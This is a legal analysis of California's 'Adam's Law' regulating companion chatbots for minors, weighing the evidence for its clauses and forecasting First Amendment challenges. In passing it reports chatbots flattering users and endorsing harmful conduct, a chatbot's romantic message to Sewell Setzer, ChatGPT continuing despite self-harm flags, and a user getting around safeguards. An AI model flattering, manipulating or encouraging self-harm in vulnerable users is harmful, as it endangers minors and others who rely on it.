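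The result fits the Legislature's theory that chatbots displace friendships, but it is weak proof. Heavy use at the start did not by itself predict lower well-being later, and the indirect effects were very small, about two or three hundredths of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with friends and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they could not tell which changed first. For example, a person whose friends moved away might talk to a chatbot more because they were lonely. The main models adjust for age but include no separate result for minors.

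The follow-up also gives some idea of what people use Character.AI for. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots, 42.3 percent described theirs as a supportive companion and 3.6 percent as a romantic or intimate partner. A court considering the romance clause should know that romantic use was rare, at least in this group.

Research closer to teenagers' own experience is mostly descriptive. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorts Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers into 53 topics, including emotional support, attachment and trouble with schoolwork. The researchers searched specifically for discussions of relationships and possible overreliance, so their results don't show how common either is among teenagers. The earlier research reviewed in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) includes findings that companion chatbots ease loneliness and distress,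 and findings of unhealthy dependence.

In one survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, 3 percent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. All were adults describing their own experience, and they might have recovered without the app. But a challenger can cite their accounts if California can cite those of teenagers who say a chatbot made them worse.

### The Raine and Setzer records

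Adam Raine's case gives California its most detailed evidence. His parents' complaint quotes months of conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If that is true, OpenAI could detect the danger but did not act, which is the failure the law's crisis protocol addresses.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, the company said that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can repeatedly give someone good advice and still do serious harm in another conversation.

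According to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the chatbot Sewell Setzer had fallen in love with ended by telling him, "Please come home to me." Those words do not mention suicide, so a filter that looked only for talk of self-harm could have missed them. This is California's best argument that it needs a rule on simulated romance as well as one on self-harm. The case settled, so no court decided whether the romance contributed to his death.

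The Assembly privacy committee's staff listed eight incidents in which people alleged that a chatbot had contributed to self-harm or violence. Five involved minors. Six involved ChatGPT rather than a companion app, which supports the Legislature's decision to cover general-purpose chatbots. But the list doesn't show how often such incidents happen, or how many would have happened without a chatbot.

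The same difficulty affects a larger number in that analysis, where staff reported that roughly 560,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. Many people with those conditions would use a popular product even if it had no effect on them. To show causation, the state would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. The findings of Kim and colleagues make that comparison more important for minors, because if troubled children are drawn to warm chatbots, surveys will find more troubled children among users regardless of the chatbots' effects.

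### Rules on what a chatbot may say

**Self-harm and crises.** The evidence supports these duties best. The logs in the lawsuits are specific, the harm is very serious, and even critics of chatbot regulation want something done. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposes most of what California enacted but recommends that policymakers address conversations about suicidal thoughts. A court applying strict scrutiny could uphold the core of clause i, though perhaps not its extension to "severe emotional harm to others."

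The rule against discouraging breaks also has fairly direct support, from the study of goodbyes. The rule does not restrict the rest of the conversation, and it is hard to think of a helpful reply it would prevent.

The bill had no separate clauses on simulated romance, claims of a special bond or encouraging emotional reliance when the Assembly privacy committee analyzed it in July. CFT, a teachers' union, had asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children, and staff suggested that the bill's author consider a similar New York bill. Legislators then added the three clauses.

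In the July analysis, staff defended the bill as covering "narrow specified abhorrent content" that an adult would probably be liable for saying to a child. That description fits sexual solicitation and urging a child to commit suicide, but it doesn't fit telling a 17-year-old "you can always lean on me," which a caring relative might say and which clause xii may now restrict.

A narrower romance rule could exempt plainly fictional role-play, apply only to younger minors, or cover only chatbots that present their affection as real. California would answer that a depressed 14-year-old can lose track of which affection is fictional, as Sewell allegedly did. That supports a strict rule for some minors, but not necessarily for a 17-year-old writing a love story.

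**Claims of emotion.** The warm chatbot in the experiment by Kim and her colleagues would probably violate clause vii, since it says that it is proud of the student and that it hates what happened. It also encourages the student to raise the problem with the group, which is good advice, and the plainer chatbot gives much the same advice without claiming feelings. Kim and her colleagues concluded that children found the two similarly helpful, although the warm one's average score was somewhat higher (4.29 versus 3.88). The clause therefore seems to deprive children of little practical help, but it removes a style that many of them like.

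The evidence on flattery does not match the text of clause xiii. The *Science* study that staff cited found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct 49 percent more often than people did, but the clause forbids praise "disproportionate to the context." A chatbot could comply with the clause while telling a boy, without praising him, that he was right to lie to his girlfriend. It might also violate it harmlessly, by telling him that his guitar solo was the best it had ever heard.

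The July version was closer to the research because it dealt with validating a user's preferences. Industry groups complained that its definition was subjective. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) had called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless amended. The Chamber's coalition wanted the law to prohibit specific, identifiable conduct. The final wording is simpler but no more specific.

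Senate staff inadvertently gave challengers an argument against the flattery clause. They wrote that the bill's advertising limits avoided the vagueness problems of California's design code because those limits were clear prohibitions rather than "subjective requirements based on the potential detriment to a child." By that reasoning, the flattery clause looks vague. The advertising limits are also easier to defend on the merits. Staff compared a paid recommendation from a chatbot to learning that your best friend took money to suggest a restaurant.

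Clause ii, on diagnosis and treatment, could burden a teenager who is looking for help. A 16-year-old who describes a panic attack might benefit from a breathing exercise, but an operator could worry that offering one counts as trying to "treat" an anxiety disorder. The Chamber's coalition objected that the rule did not separate harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith replies. A court might read the provision that protects information about "unsafe circumstances" to allow some of this help. The state has examples of dangerous advice, including a chatbot that allegedly told a child to stop taking psychiatric medication, but a rule against such advice would be much narrower than a rule against all treatment.

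### Time limits and other defaults

The best evidence for the one-hour session limit comes from OpenAI. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations because parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. A session limit addresses that problem whatever the conversation is about. The law does not say how long a minor must wait before starting another session, but with memory off, the new session would begin without the old conversation. OpenAI has since released new models, so the state would have to show that the weakness remains.

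No study described here supports a limit of exactly two hours a day. Zhang and colleagues found that sustained use was associated with less time spent with people in person, but they did not identify the number of hours at which harm begins. Intermediate scrutiny does not require that precision, since legislators have to choose some number. The larger problem is that the limit may not reduce the harm much, because a lonely 14-year-old could spend two hours with each of four companies' chatbots and see nobody all day.

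The limit could also end a conversation while a minor is in distress. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, has no express exception for this. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts a minute before her two hours end, the operator must refer her to a crisis service, but the law does not clearly allow the chatbot to keep talking with her until she contacts one. A court could interpret the crisis protocol as allowing it, though the Legislature could have settled the question by adding a sentence.

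TechNet argued that fixed limits also undercut the risk assessments, which already let the state fit the protections to each product. California can reply that an operator that profits from long conversations is badly placed to decide how long they should last.

The memory default is easier to defend because it has a safety exception, which lets an operator keep information it needs to protect the child, such as an earlier mention of self-harm. The notification default became harder to defend during drafting. In April it covered midnight to 6 a.m. and school hours on weekdays, when a message could interrupt sleep or class. The final law turns notifications off at all times unless a parent changes the setting. The state must now explain what harm a message does at 5 p.m. on a Saturday, and a judge will know that legislators had a narrower version available.

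### What the law leaves out

Adam's Law is less vulnerable than California's video game law was to the charge that it covers only part of the problem. The news site Transformer, in *Six states, one playbook*, describes chatbot bills elsewhere whose exception for web applications could exempt Meta and Google. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have sought rules that leave out some of their key products. California's definition has no such exception.

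Most of the remaining exceptions have reasons behind them. The exclusion for smart speakers applies only to devices that do not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir emotions. The exclusion for customer service bots is harder to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* points out that one chatbot can both answer support questions and hold wider conversations, so an operator may not know whether the exclusion covers it. The exemption for colleges is odd because some first-year students are 17. But a college tutoring bot is unlikely to engage students romantically, and the Supreme Court has said that a state need not address every part of a problem at once.

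### Whether something less restrictive would work

ITIF's main alternative is to leave more to parents. Ambrose wants devices to offer an optional "child flag" that tells apps and websites when a user is underage, along with parental controls over time, privacy and content. The same paper advises policymakers against mandatory time limits, content restrictions and scapegoating sycophancy. Under ITIF's approach, parents could set a 30-minute limit or no limit at all.

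Companies already offer some of this. Assembly staff noted that by July 2026, OpenAI let parents link to a teenager's account, turn off memory and receive a notice if its systems detected acute distress. Meta had introduced daily time limits and summaries of children's chats. A challenger would compare these tools to the game ratings that helped defeat the law in Brown. California would point out that OpenAI announced its controls only after the Raines sued, and that controls a parent must switch on do nothing for children whose parents don't know about them. The state's reply is strongest for the crisis duties. For time limits, the state might get most of the same benefit from a law that required companies to offer and promote the controls but didn't set the hours.

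Disclosure alone would probably not be enough. A notice telling minors that they are talking to AI is easy to defend, and the Assembly judiciary committee's staff expected it to survive as a factual disclosure. But the Assembly privacy committee quoted research finding that users often know a companion is artificial and still respond to it emotionally. Minnesota's attorney general also warned that design features can make a chatbot seem human despite reminders that it isn't. A label could correct a child's false belief that the chatbot is human, but a child who knows it is artificial may still become attached to it.

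Several industry groups asked California to wait and learn from SB 243, a milder law that had been in force for only a few months. Operators' first reports under SB 243, including how often they referred users to crisis services, are due on July 1, 2027, the day most of Adam's Law takes effect. Waiting would have produced better evidence but risked more deaths. Courts don't require a legislature to wait for one law's results before passing another, but the timing makes it harder for the state to show that SB 243 had failed.

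The remaining alternative is to enforce existing law, which FIRE prefers for most AI harms. Some child safety advocates also want to rely more on liability. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law endorsed by more than 70 organizations, treats a harmful chatbot like a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. This approach lets a company choose its own safeguards and makes it pay if they are inadequate. But it leaves the hardest questions for trial, after someone has been hurt, and families must still prove that the chatbot caused the injury. A judge is unlikely to think that damages after a suicide protect children as well as a crisis protocol that might prevent it. The evidence that excessive praise seriously harms minors is thin, however, so a judge could reasonably conclude that liability for proven injuries is enough in that case.

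## How a lawsuit would probably proceed

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have filed or announced a lawsuit over Adam's Law, but a challenge would surprise few people in Sacramento. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Senator Padilla raised possible constitutional problems with his own earlier chatbot bill.

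In the autumn of 2026, the technology industry sued over laws that take effect sooner than Adam's Law. Meta, TikTok and Google challenged AB 1709, California's ban on addictive social media features for children, which takes effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). NetChoice sued in October over AB 56, which requires mental health warnings on social media in California (Bilyk, 2026, *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'*), and in November over child safety laws in New York and Vermont (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*).

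Any forecast of a suit against Adam's Law is best based on earlier cases against California, especially the long litigation over the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit left some of that act blocked and lifted the block on the rest. A judge who followed its approach would probably block parts of Adam's Law and allow the rest.

### Who could sue

NetChoice is the most likely plaintiff. It has challenged several California laws of this kind, and its members include Google and Meta, which run chatbots. A trade group can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could sue alone and the claim does not depend on evidence specific to each member. NetChoice did not meet the second condition in the SB 976 case on personalized feeds, and it could fail again if a claim depended on how each company trains its chatbot.

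After that setback, several companies sued over SB 976 in their own names, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. A chatbot company could do the same. Elon Musk's xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a law against "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Mike Masnick called it a good lawsuit in a post collected in Techdirt's *strict scrutiny*, though he made clear that he thought little of the product.

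An operator that sues alone can show a judge exactly how it instructs and tests its chatbot. But California could demand internal documents, such as those on how the company measured flattery, and lawyers for injured families would want to see them too. OpenAI would be an especially awkward plaintiff because it is defending the suit by Adam Raine's parents and proposed a ballot measure on the same subject in early 2026.

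FIRE would more naturally represent users. In January 2024, it sued Utah on behalf of residents who objected to the state's social media law. FIRE's *VICTORY* announced that federal officials had agreed to stop censoring a Facebook group and an app, both created by private citizens to report on immigration enforcement.

To have **standing**, a plaintiff must show an injury that the law causes and that a court order could fix. Operators can do this easily because they must spend money to comply or risk penalties. Users have a harder time because the law affects them only through companies. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue over federal pressure to remove posts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing them. Many chatbot companies have their own rules against romance with minors, so a teenager who wants romantic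 replies may be unable to show that blocking clause x would bring them back. Users could more easily show standing to challenge the time limits, because few companies would cut off a 17-year-old after two hours unless the law required it.

A minor usually sues through a parent, but a parent willing to sue over the two-hour limit could instead link an account and lift it. The state would therefore argue that the family has no real injury. FIRE could avoid this argument by representing an emancipated minor, someone under 18 whom the law has released from parental control. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, an emancipated minor is still a "child," but the definition of "parent" excludes the minor's mother and father. Read literally, the law gives nobody the power to lift the limits for an emancipated 17-year-old who lives alone and has a job.

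An adult who gets the minors' version of a chatbot could join the same complaint. Including both users and companies as plaintiffs would also reduce the risk from the Ohio ruling, in which two judges refused to let NetChoice assert minors' rights.

The complaint would name the Attorney General as a defendant, because a state is generally immune from being sued. That was enough in the design code case, since only the Attorney General could enforce that act. Adam's Law also lets local prosecutors seek penalties, so a careful plaintiff would name some of them too. No plaintiff could name every family that might later sue for damages, and an order against the Attorney General would not bind those families.

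### When a suit would come

Federal courts wait until a dispute is ripe, meaning definite enough to decide. The rules on chatbot replies and the time limits are probably ripe already, because the statute spells them out without leaving details to an agency. The age check in a web browser may not be ripe, because it uses a standard from SB 976, and the Ninth Circuit declined to rule on that law's age checks while the regulations were unwritten. A challenge to the audits might also look premature, since the first ones are not due until January 2029.

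Companies tend to sue shortly before a law takes effect. NetChoice (2024) filed its complaint against SB 976 seven weeks before the law's start date, and the suits over AB 1709 came about eight weeks ahead. On that pattern, someone would challenge the main duties in Adam's Law by the middle of May 2027. A suit could come sooner, because chatbot operators will have to build parental controls and prepare risk assessments well before July. NetChoice sued over the design code in December 2022, a year and a half before that act was due to take effect. The section on age also appears to begin on January 1, which might prompt an earlier suit over that section alone. Waiting until June would be risky, because judges doubt that a harm is urgent when the plaintiff has delayed suing.

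A New York court may rule first. The state's chatbot law takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of Adam's Law, so a company that wants to block it has to sue sooner. NetChoice is already litigating in New York's federal courts over two other state laws, the SAFE for Kids Act and a requirement for warning labels. A decision by a federal judge in New York or by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, would not bind a judge in California. But there is so little law on chatbot replies that a California judge would take any careful opinion seriously. An opinion on whether a state may restrict what a chatbot says to a child would matter far more to Adam's Law than one on notices or age checks.

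### The Ninth Circuit's decision on the design code

California passed the design code unanimously in 2022. It applies to businesses whose online services children are "likely to access," which covers far more than social media. Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole act in 2023. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed with her about one requirement and the provisions attached to it, and told her to reconsider the rest. She then blocked the whole act again and, as a fallback, seven individual provisions.

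Judge Milan Smith wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion of March 12, 2026, which sorted the act as follows.

| Provision | Status after the decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of which businesses the act covers | Released | NetChoice had not shown how the definition works across all those businesses |
| Duty to estimate users' ages | Released | The text does not plainly restrict content, and a business can instead protect every user as a child |
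| Four limits on using children's data | Blocked | "Materially detrimental" and "best interests of children" are too vague |
| Limit on dark patterns | Blocked | It depends on the same undefined idea of detriment |
| Reports on risks to children | Blocked since 2024 | They compel businesses to speak about harmful content |
| 90 days to correct a violation | Blocked since 2024 | Its wording depends on the reports |
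| The act's other provisions | Released | NetChoice had not shown that they must fall along with the 90-day period |

"Released" means the court lifted the order and sent the issue back to Freeman, without declaring those provisions constitutional. The opinion also leaves some doubt about the seventh provision on Freeman's list, which requires businesses to enforce their own published policies. A footnote puts that provision outside the appeal, but the closing order lifts every block except those on data use and dark patterns.

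NetChoice had argued that the coverage definition made the whole act content-based, because a business must look at its content to learn whether children are likely to visit. Smith found that the definition has six indicators, any one of which is enough for the act to cover a business. Some require looking at content, such as whether a service features cartoons or celebrities who appeal to children. Others depend only on how many of its users are children. California had suggested that the act might cover Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo, but NetChoice did not directly address those examples and talked almost entirely about companies that publish content.

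For that reason, the facial challenge failed Moody's test. The panel conceded that surveying every online service might be "daunting, if not impossible," but said NetChoice had chosen to bring a facial challenge. It could have pursued as-applied claims for particular members. It had pleaded some, but its motion gave them a single sentence. The privacy group EPIC argues more generally in *Amicus Briefs* that facial challenges before enforcement should be rare because they depart from the normal rules of litigation.

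Adam's Law would be easier to challenge on its face than the design code. It covers only chatbots that can act as companions, a much smaller group than every website children visit, so a trade group could realistically describe them all. The flattery clause also raises much the same question for every operator. In the design code case, the Ninth Circuit likewise treated the required reports on risks to children as posing the same constitutional problem for every business. A facial challenge to the flattery clause could therefore succeed even if one to the entire statute failed.

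The ruling on age estimation helps California less than it appears to, because the two laws' protections differ. Smith stressed that a business could avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the children's protections, and Adam's Law offers the same choice. But the design code's protections concern privacy and data, while those in Adam's Law include a two-hour limit and rules on what the chatbot may say. An operator that treats all its users as minors therefore restricts adults' conversations too.

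### Reports, audits and notices

The plaintiffs would probably also allege that the law forces operators to speak. The leading Ninth Circuit case is X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), another opinion by Judge Smith. It concerned AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on how they handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. NetChoice's *X Mounts Legal Challenge Against Yet Another California Law* called AB 587 censorship "disguised as a transparency law."

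The trial judge had refused to block AB 587, treating the reports as factual disclosures by a business. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that a company cannot explain what it counts as hate speech without taking a position on a contested subject, so the reports were more than commercial speech and faced strict scrutiny. The state could have informed consumers with a narrower requirement, such as asking companies only whether they moderate a category of speech. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

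An operator that admits minors must publish a child safety policy that includes a high-level description of its measures against the fourteen behaviors. A challenger would say this repeats the mistake in AB 587, because the state picks the controversial topics and the company must explain itself on each. Companies and philosophers disagree, for instance, about whether a chatbot may claim to be conscious. California would reply that parents need to know how a product works and that the policy describes features rather than opinions. California's argument seems better for most of the policy, but it is weaker for flattery and romance, where the company would have to describe which expressions of warmth it considers excessive.

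Adam's Law requires an operator to assess the harms its chatbot may cause minors and to mitigate the risks it finds. This risk assessment duty is more open to challenge because it resembles the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. For those reports, the design code required businesses to judge whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this requirement compelled speech and made businesses act as censors for the state.

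California wrote the new law to avoid some of the problem. The law defines the relevant harms, refers to a chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation" rather than its content, and does not require operators to file the assessment with the state. But a chatbot can harm a child psychologically mainly through what it writes, so assessing that harm means evaluating speech, and mitigating it means changing speech. Assessing financial loss or privacy would not raise the same problem. The outcome is hard to predict. A judge might block the assessment requirement for psychological harm alone, or might uphold it as the kind of testing that any maker of a risky product must do.

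**Audits.** Operators would object to paying an outsider to write about their failings and then publishing a summary. The auditor must describe any "material deviations" from the law and the reasons for them. California can compare this to a financial audit or a fire inspection, which is mostly a fair comparison because the auditor reports on what the operator did. The full report also stays confidential. But if a court struck down the flattery clause, the state could hardly keep requiring an auditor to check compliance with it.

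**Notices to minors.** NetChoice's recent cases are about forced messages. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports NetChoice's claim that AB 56 makes websites "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) makes the same complaint about that state's warnings. A court has blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

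These cases pose little danger to the AI notice in Adam's Law, because the notice truthfully tells users they are talking to software, whereas a warning that social media harms mental health makes a claim that scientists dispute. A challenger would do better to attack how often the notice appears. In 2019 the full Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco health warning on soda advertisements because the warning had to fill a fifth of each ad. A notice that interrupted a chatbot's bedtime story every few minutes might be excessive too, but Adam's Law requires only that the operator repeat the notice "periodically."

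The duty to "actively promote" parental controls is more unusual. An operator that thinks older teenagers deserve privacy would have to run tutorials encouraging parents to supervise them. In National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers opposed to abortion tell clients about state-funded abortions. California would point out that the centers had to advertise someone else's service, while a chatbot company would be describing its own feature.

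### Vague terms

Alito voted against the video game law in Brown because it was too vague, and a challenger would make the same objection to Adam's Law. A vague law lets officials enforce it as they please, and cautious speakers will avoid even legal speech if they can't tell what the law forbids. A complaint would quote several phrases from Adam's Law as examples of vagueness.

| Words in the statute | What an operator might ask | California's probable answer |
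|---|---|---|
| "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | How good must a poem be before high praise is fair? | People recognize flattery, and the duty is only to take reasonable measures |
| "special or unique relationship" | May a tutoring bot say it has learned how a student thinks? | The clause concerns a claimed bond, not a record of past lessons |
| "reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support" | Does "talk to me whenever you feel low" count? | Offering comfort is lawful, and urging a child to depend on it is not |
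| "severe emotional harm to others" | Who decides what is severe? | Judges and juries use similar words in ordinary injury suits |
| "credible and imminent threat" | How certain must the operator be before it alerts a parent? | The duty begins only when the operator itself finds such a threat |
| "other protective design features" | Which ones? | Those that address risks in the operator's own assessment |

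Both sides could cite the March 2026 decision. Smith objected that "materially detrimental" could include sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings, and that a business might be liable because a single child reacted badly. He also rejected the state's comparison with custody cases. A family court can decide what is in one child's best interests after hearing evidence about that child, but a website would have to decide in advance for millions of children.

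Adam's Law avoids several of these faults. Psychological harm must be "severe," and the standard is "a reasonable child" rather than any child who uses the product. The data limits list the permitted uses instead of referring to children's best interests. The ban on dark patterns applies only to the screens for the law's own safety features and controls, and it does not mention detriment. These provisions should survive a vagueness claim that the design code's versions did not.

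The flattery clause has no such protection, because "disproportionate" requires a standard and the statute contains none. Requiring a prosecutor to prove negligence or intent may not save it either. California argued that the design code was clear because a business had to have "reason to know" of the harm, and Smith answered that this could not help when the harm was undefined. I therefore expect clause xiii to be the first struck down for vagueness, and clause xii to be the next most vulnerable.

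The same argument is less promising against the age check. NetChoice is suing Vermont partly because the state's law requires "proportionate" age assurance without defining the term or protecting a company that picks the wrong method, according to Sugue (2026), in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*. Adam's Law at least tells operators to start with the device signal.

### Section 230 and federal law

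A complaint would probably also claim that federal law overrides the statute. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. Meta, TikTok and Google rely on it against AB 1709 (Law360, *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*), and the judge in Kohls v. Bonta used it in August 2025 against AB 2655, a California law on election deepfakes. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the operator's own system writes the reply, though a company might invoke it for characters that users created. Freeman rejected NetChoice's claims against the design code under Section 230 and the federal children's privacy law, partly because the parties had said too little about them. Congress could also override state chatbot laws directly. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin,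 2026) opposed one federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, in July, when it was still a proposal. Section 21818 of Adam's Law would help California with any smaller conflict, because it provides that the chapter does not require an operator to violate federal law.

### The preliminary injunction

The plaintiff would ask for a preliminary injunction before July 1, 2027. It would have to show that it will probably win, that without an injunction it will suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor an order. Losing free speech rights even briefly usually counts as such harm. In the design code case, California contested little besides the likelihood of success, and the hearing on Adam's Law would probably center on that question too. The state might fight harder over harm this time, since Judge Davila refused to pause SB 976 for companies that had not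 shown they would be harmed.

If the judge finds some provisions invalid, California law determines whether the others can stand. They can stand only if they still make grammatical sense and can still operate without the invalid ones, and if the Legislature would have wanted them on their own. To decide the last condition, the California Supreme Court asks whether legislators would have preferred the remaining provisions to nothing.

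Most of Adam's Law passes this test. The fourteen behaviors are in separate numbered clauses, so a judge could delete the one on flattery without changing the others. A crisis protocol would also work just as well without the flattery clause. The Senate had already approved the bill 39 to 0 when the Assembly judiciary committee analyzed it in June, and legislators added the clauses on romance, special relationships and emotional reliance after that. The vote is good evidence that senators thought the bill worth passing without those clauses.

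Smith refused to strike down the whole design code along with its 90-day correction period, even though the code had no severability clause. Adam's Law has one, which creates a presumption in the state's favor. The severability clause, which CalMatters reproduces, covers invalid applications as well as invalid provisions. A judge could therefore stop California from enforcing clause x against obvious fiction but still let the state enforce it against a chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old it loves her.

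Some provisions depend more closely on each other. If a court blocked the risk assessment, the duty to mitigate the risks it identifies would have no effect. Nothing would trigger the extra audit before a risky update either, because that depends on what the assessment shows. The court blocked the design code's correction period for much the same reason, since it referred to reports that the court had blocked.

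A judge would most likely block only part of the law. I expect the order to block the flattery clause, and probably the clauses on simulated romance and emotional reliance, but to leave the crisis duties, the AI notice and the rules on obscene material in force. The judge could rule either way on the time limits, but the Ninth Circuit's approval of private accounts under SB 976 makes them more likely to survive than the rules on warmth. A plaintiff that asked only for an order against the entire statute would probably lose, as NetChoice did in March.

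A plaintiff's win might not help other companies much. In Trump v. CASA (2025), the Supreme Court said that federal judges probably may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. An order for NetChoice would therefore protect its members, but a small startup outside the group might have to bring its own case. The Court has also never settled whether a state may collect penalties for what a company did under an injunction that a higher court later reversed, so some operators may comply with a blocked rule anyway.

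### The appeal

Either side could appeal an injunction ruling immediately, without needing the trial judge's permission as the company did in Garcia. The losing side could also ask the Ninth Circuit for temporary relief. That court blocked SB 976 for several months in 2025 while it considered NetChoice's appeal, so even if California won in the trial court, the law might not take effect on July 1.

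The Ninth Circuit took about nine months to rule on SB 976 and about a year to rule on Freeman's second order, so it would probably rule on Adam's Law in the spring or summer of 2028. The judges would review the legal questions afresh but rely on the evidence the parties gave the trial judge. If the plaintiff had described only the biggest chatbots, the court could send the case back for more facts, as it has done twice in NetChoice's challenge to the design code.

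Even then, the parties would have argued only about who will probably win. The design code case was still at that stage more than three years after it began. The Florida case that reached the Supreme Court as Moody has taken even longer. According to Masnick's post collected in *moody*, the trial judge sent it to trial in June 2026, five years after first finding the law unconstitutional. The Supreme Court could step in earlier on an emergency request, but it recently let Texas and Mississippi enforce their laws while litigation continued.

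### The same defenses in a damages suit

A company may be the first to raise a constitutional argument against Adam's Law, as a defense in a suit that wasn't brought to challenge the law. Suppose that in late 2027 a 15-year-old girl has a breakdown, and her parents sue over months of replies in which a chatbot called her a genius whom her friends could never understand. The parents would rely on the law's clauses about flattery and special relationships and would have to prove serious emotional distress. The company would argue that the First Amendment forbids the state to make it pay damages for those words.

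The defendant may raise a First Amendment defense even though the government is not a party, because a court that awards damages is enforcing state law. The Supreme Court established this in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), a libel case. In Snyder v. Phelps (2011), the Court threw out a verdict against a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral, although a jury had found that the church deliberately caused the father severe distress. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, likewise reads Brown as a barrier to lawsuits as well as legislation.

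The case would probably stay in state court, since most large chatbot companies are based in California and a constitutional defense alone does not move a suit to federal court. California lets defendants file an early motion to strike claims that arise from protected speech. If the company filed one, a judge might soon have to decide whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech, and the losing side could usually appeal right away.

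A damages suit would avoid the main difficulty of a facial challenge, because the court would consider one set of conversations and one injured child instead of surveying the industry. It could hold that the flattery clause is too vague to support this claim without ruling on any others. But a grieving or frightened family would choose the case, so the facts would be much worse for the company than in a planned suit, for which FIRE would choose a client such as a thoughtful 17-year-old novelist.

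Neither an injunction against the Attorney General nor a federal ruling against the flattery clause would stop the parents from suing, although a state judge would take the ruling seriously. The parents could also plead negligence, since section 21817 preserves every other remedy. Florida's attorney general is already using general law in this way, in a suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to model their suits on that complaint. A company that defeated clause xiii would still have to defend its chatbot's praise before a jury against a claim of careless design, unless the court accepted its free speech defense to that claim too.
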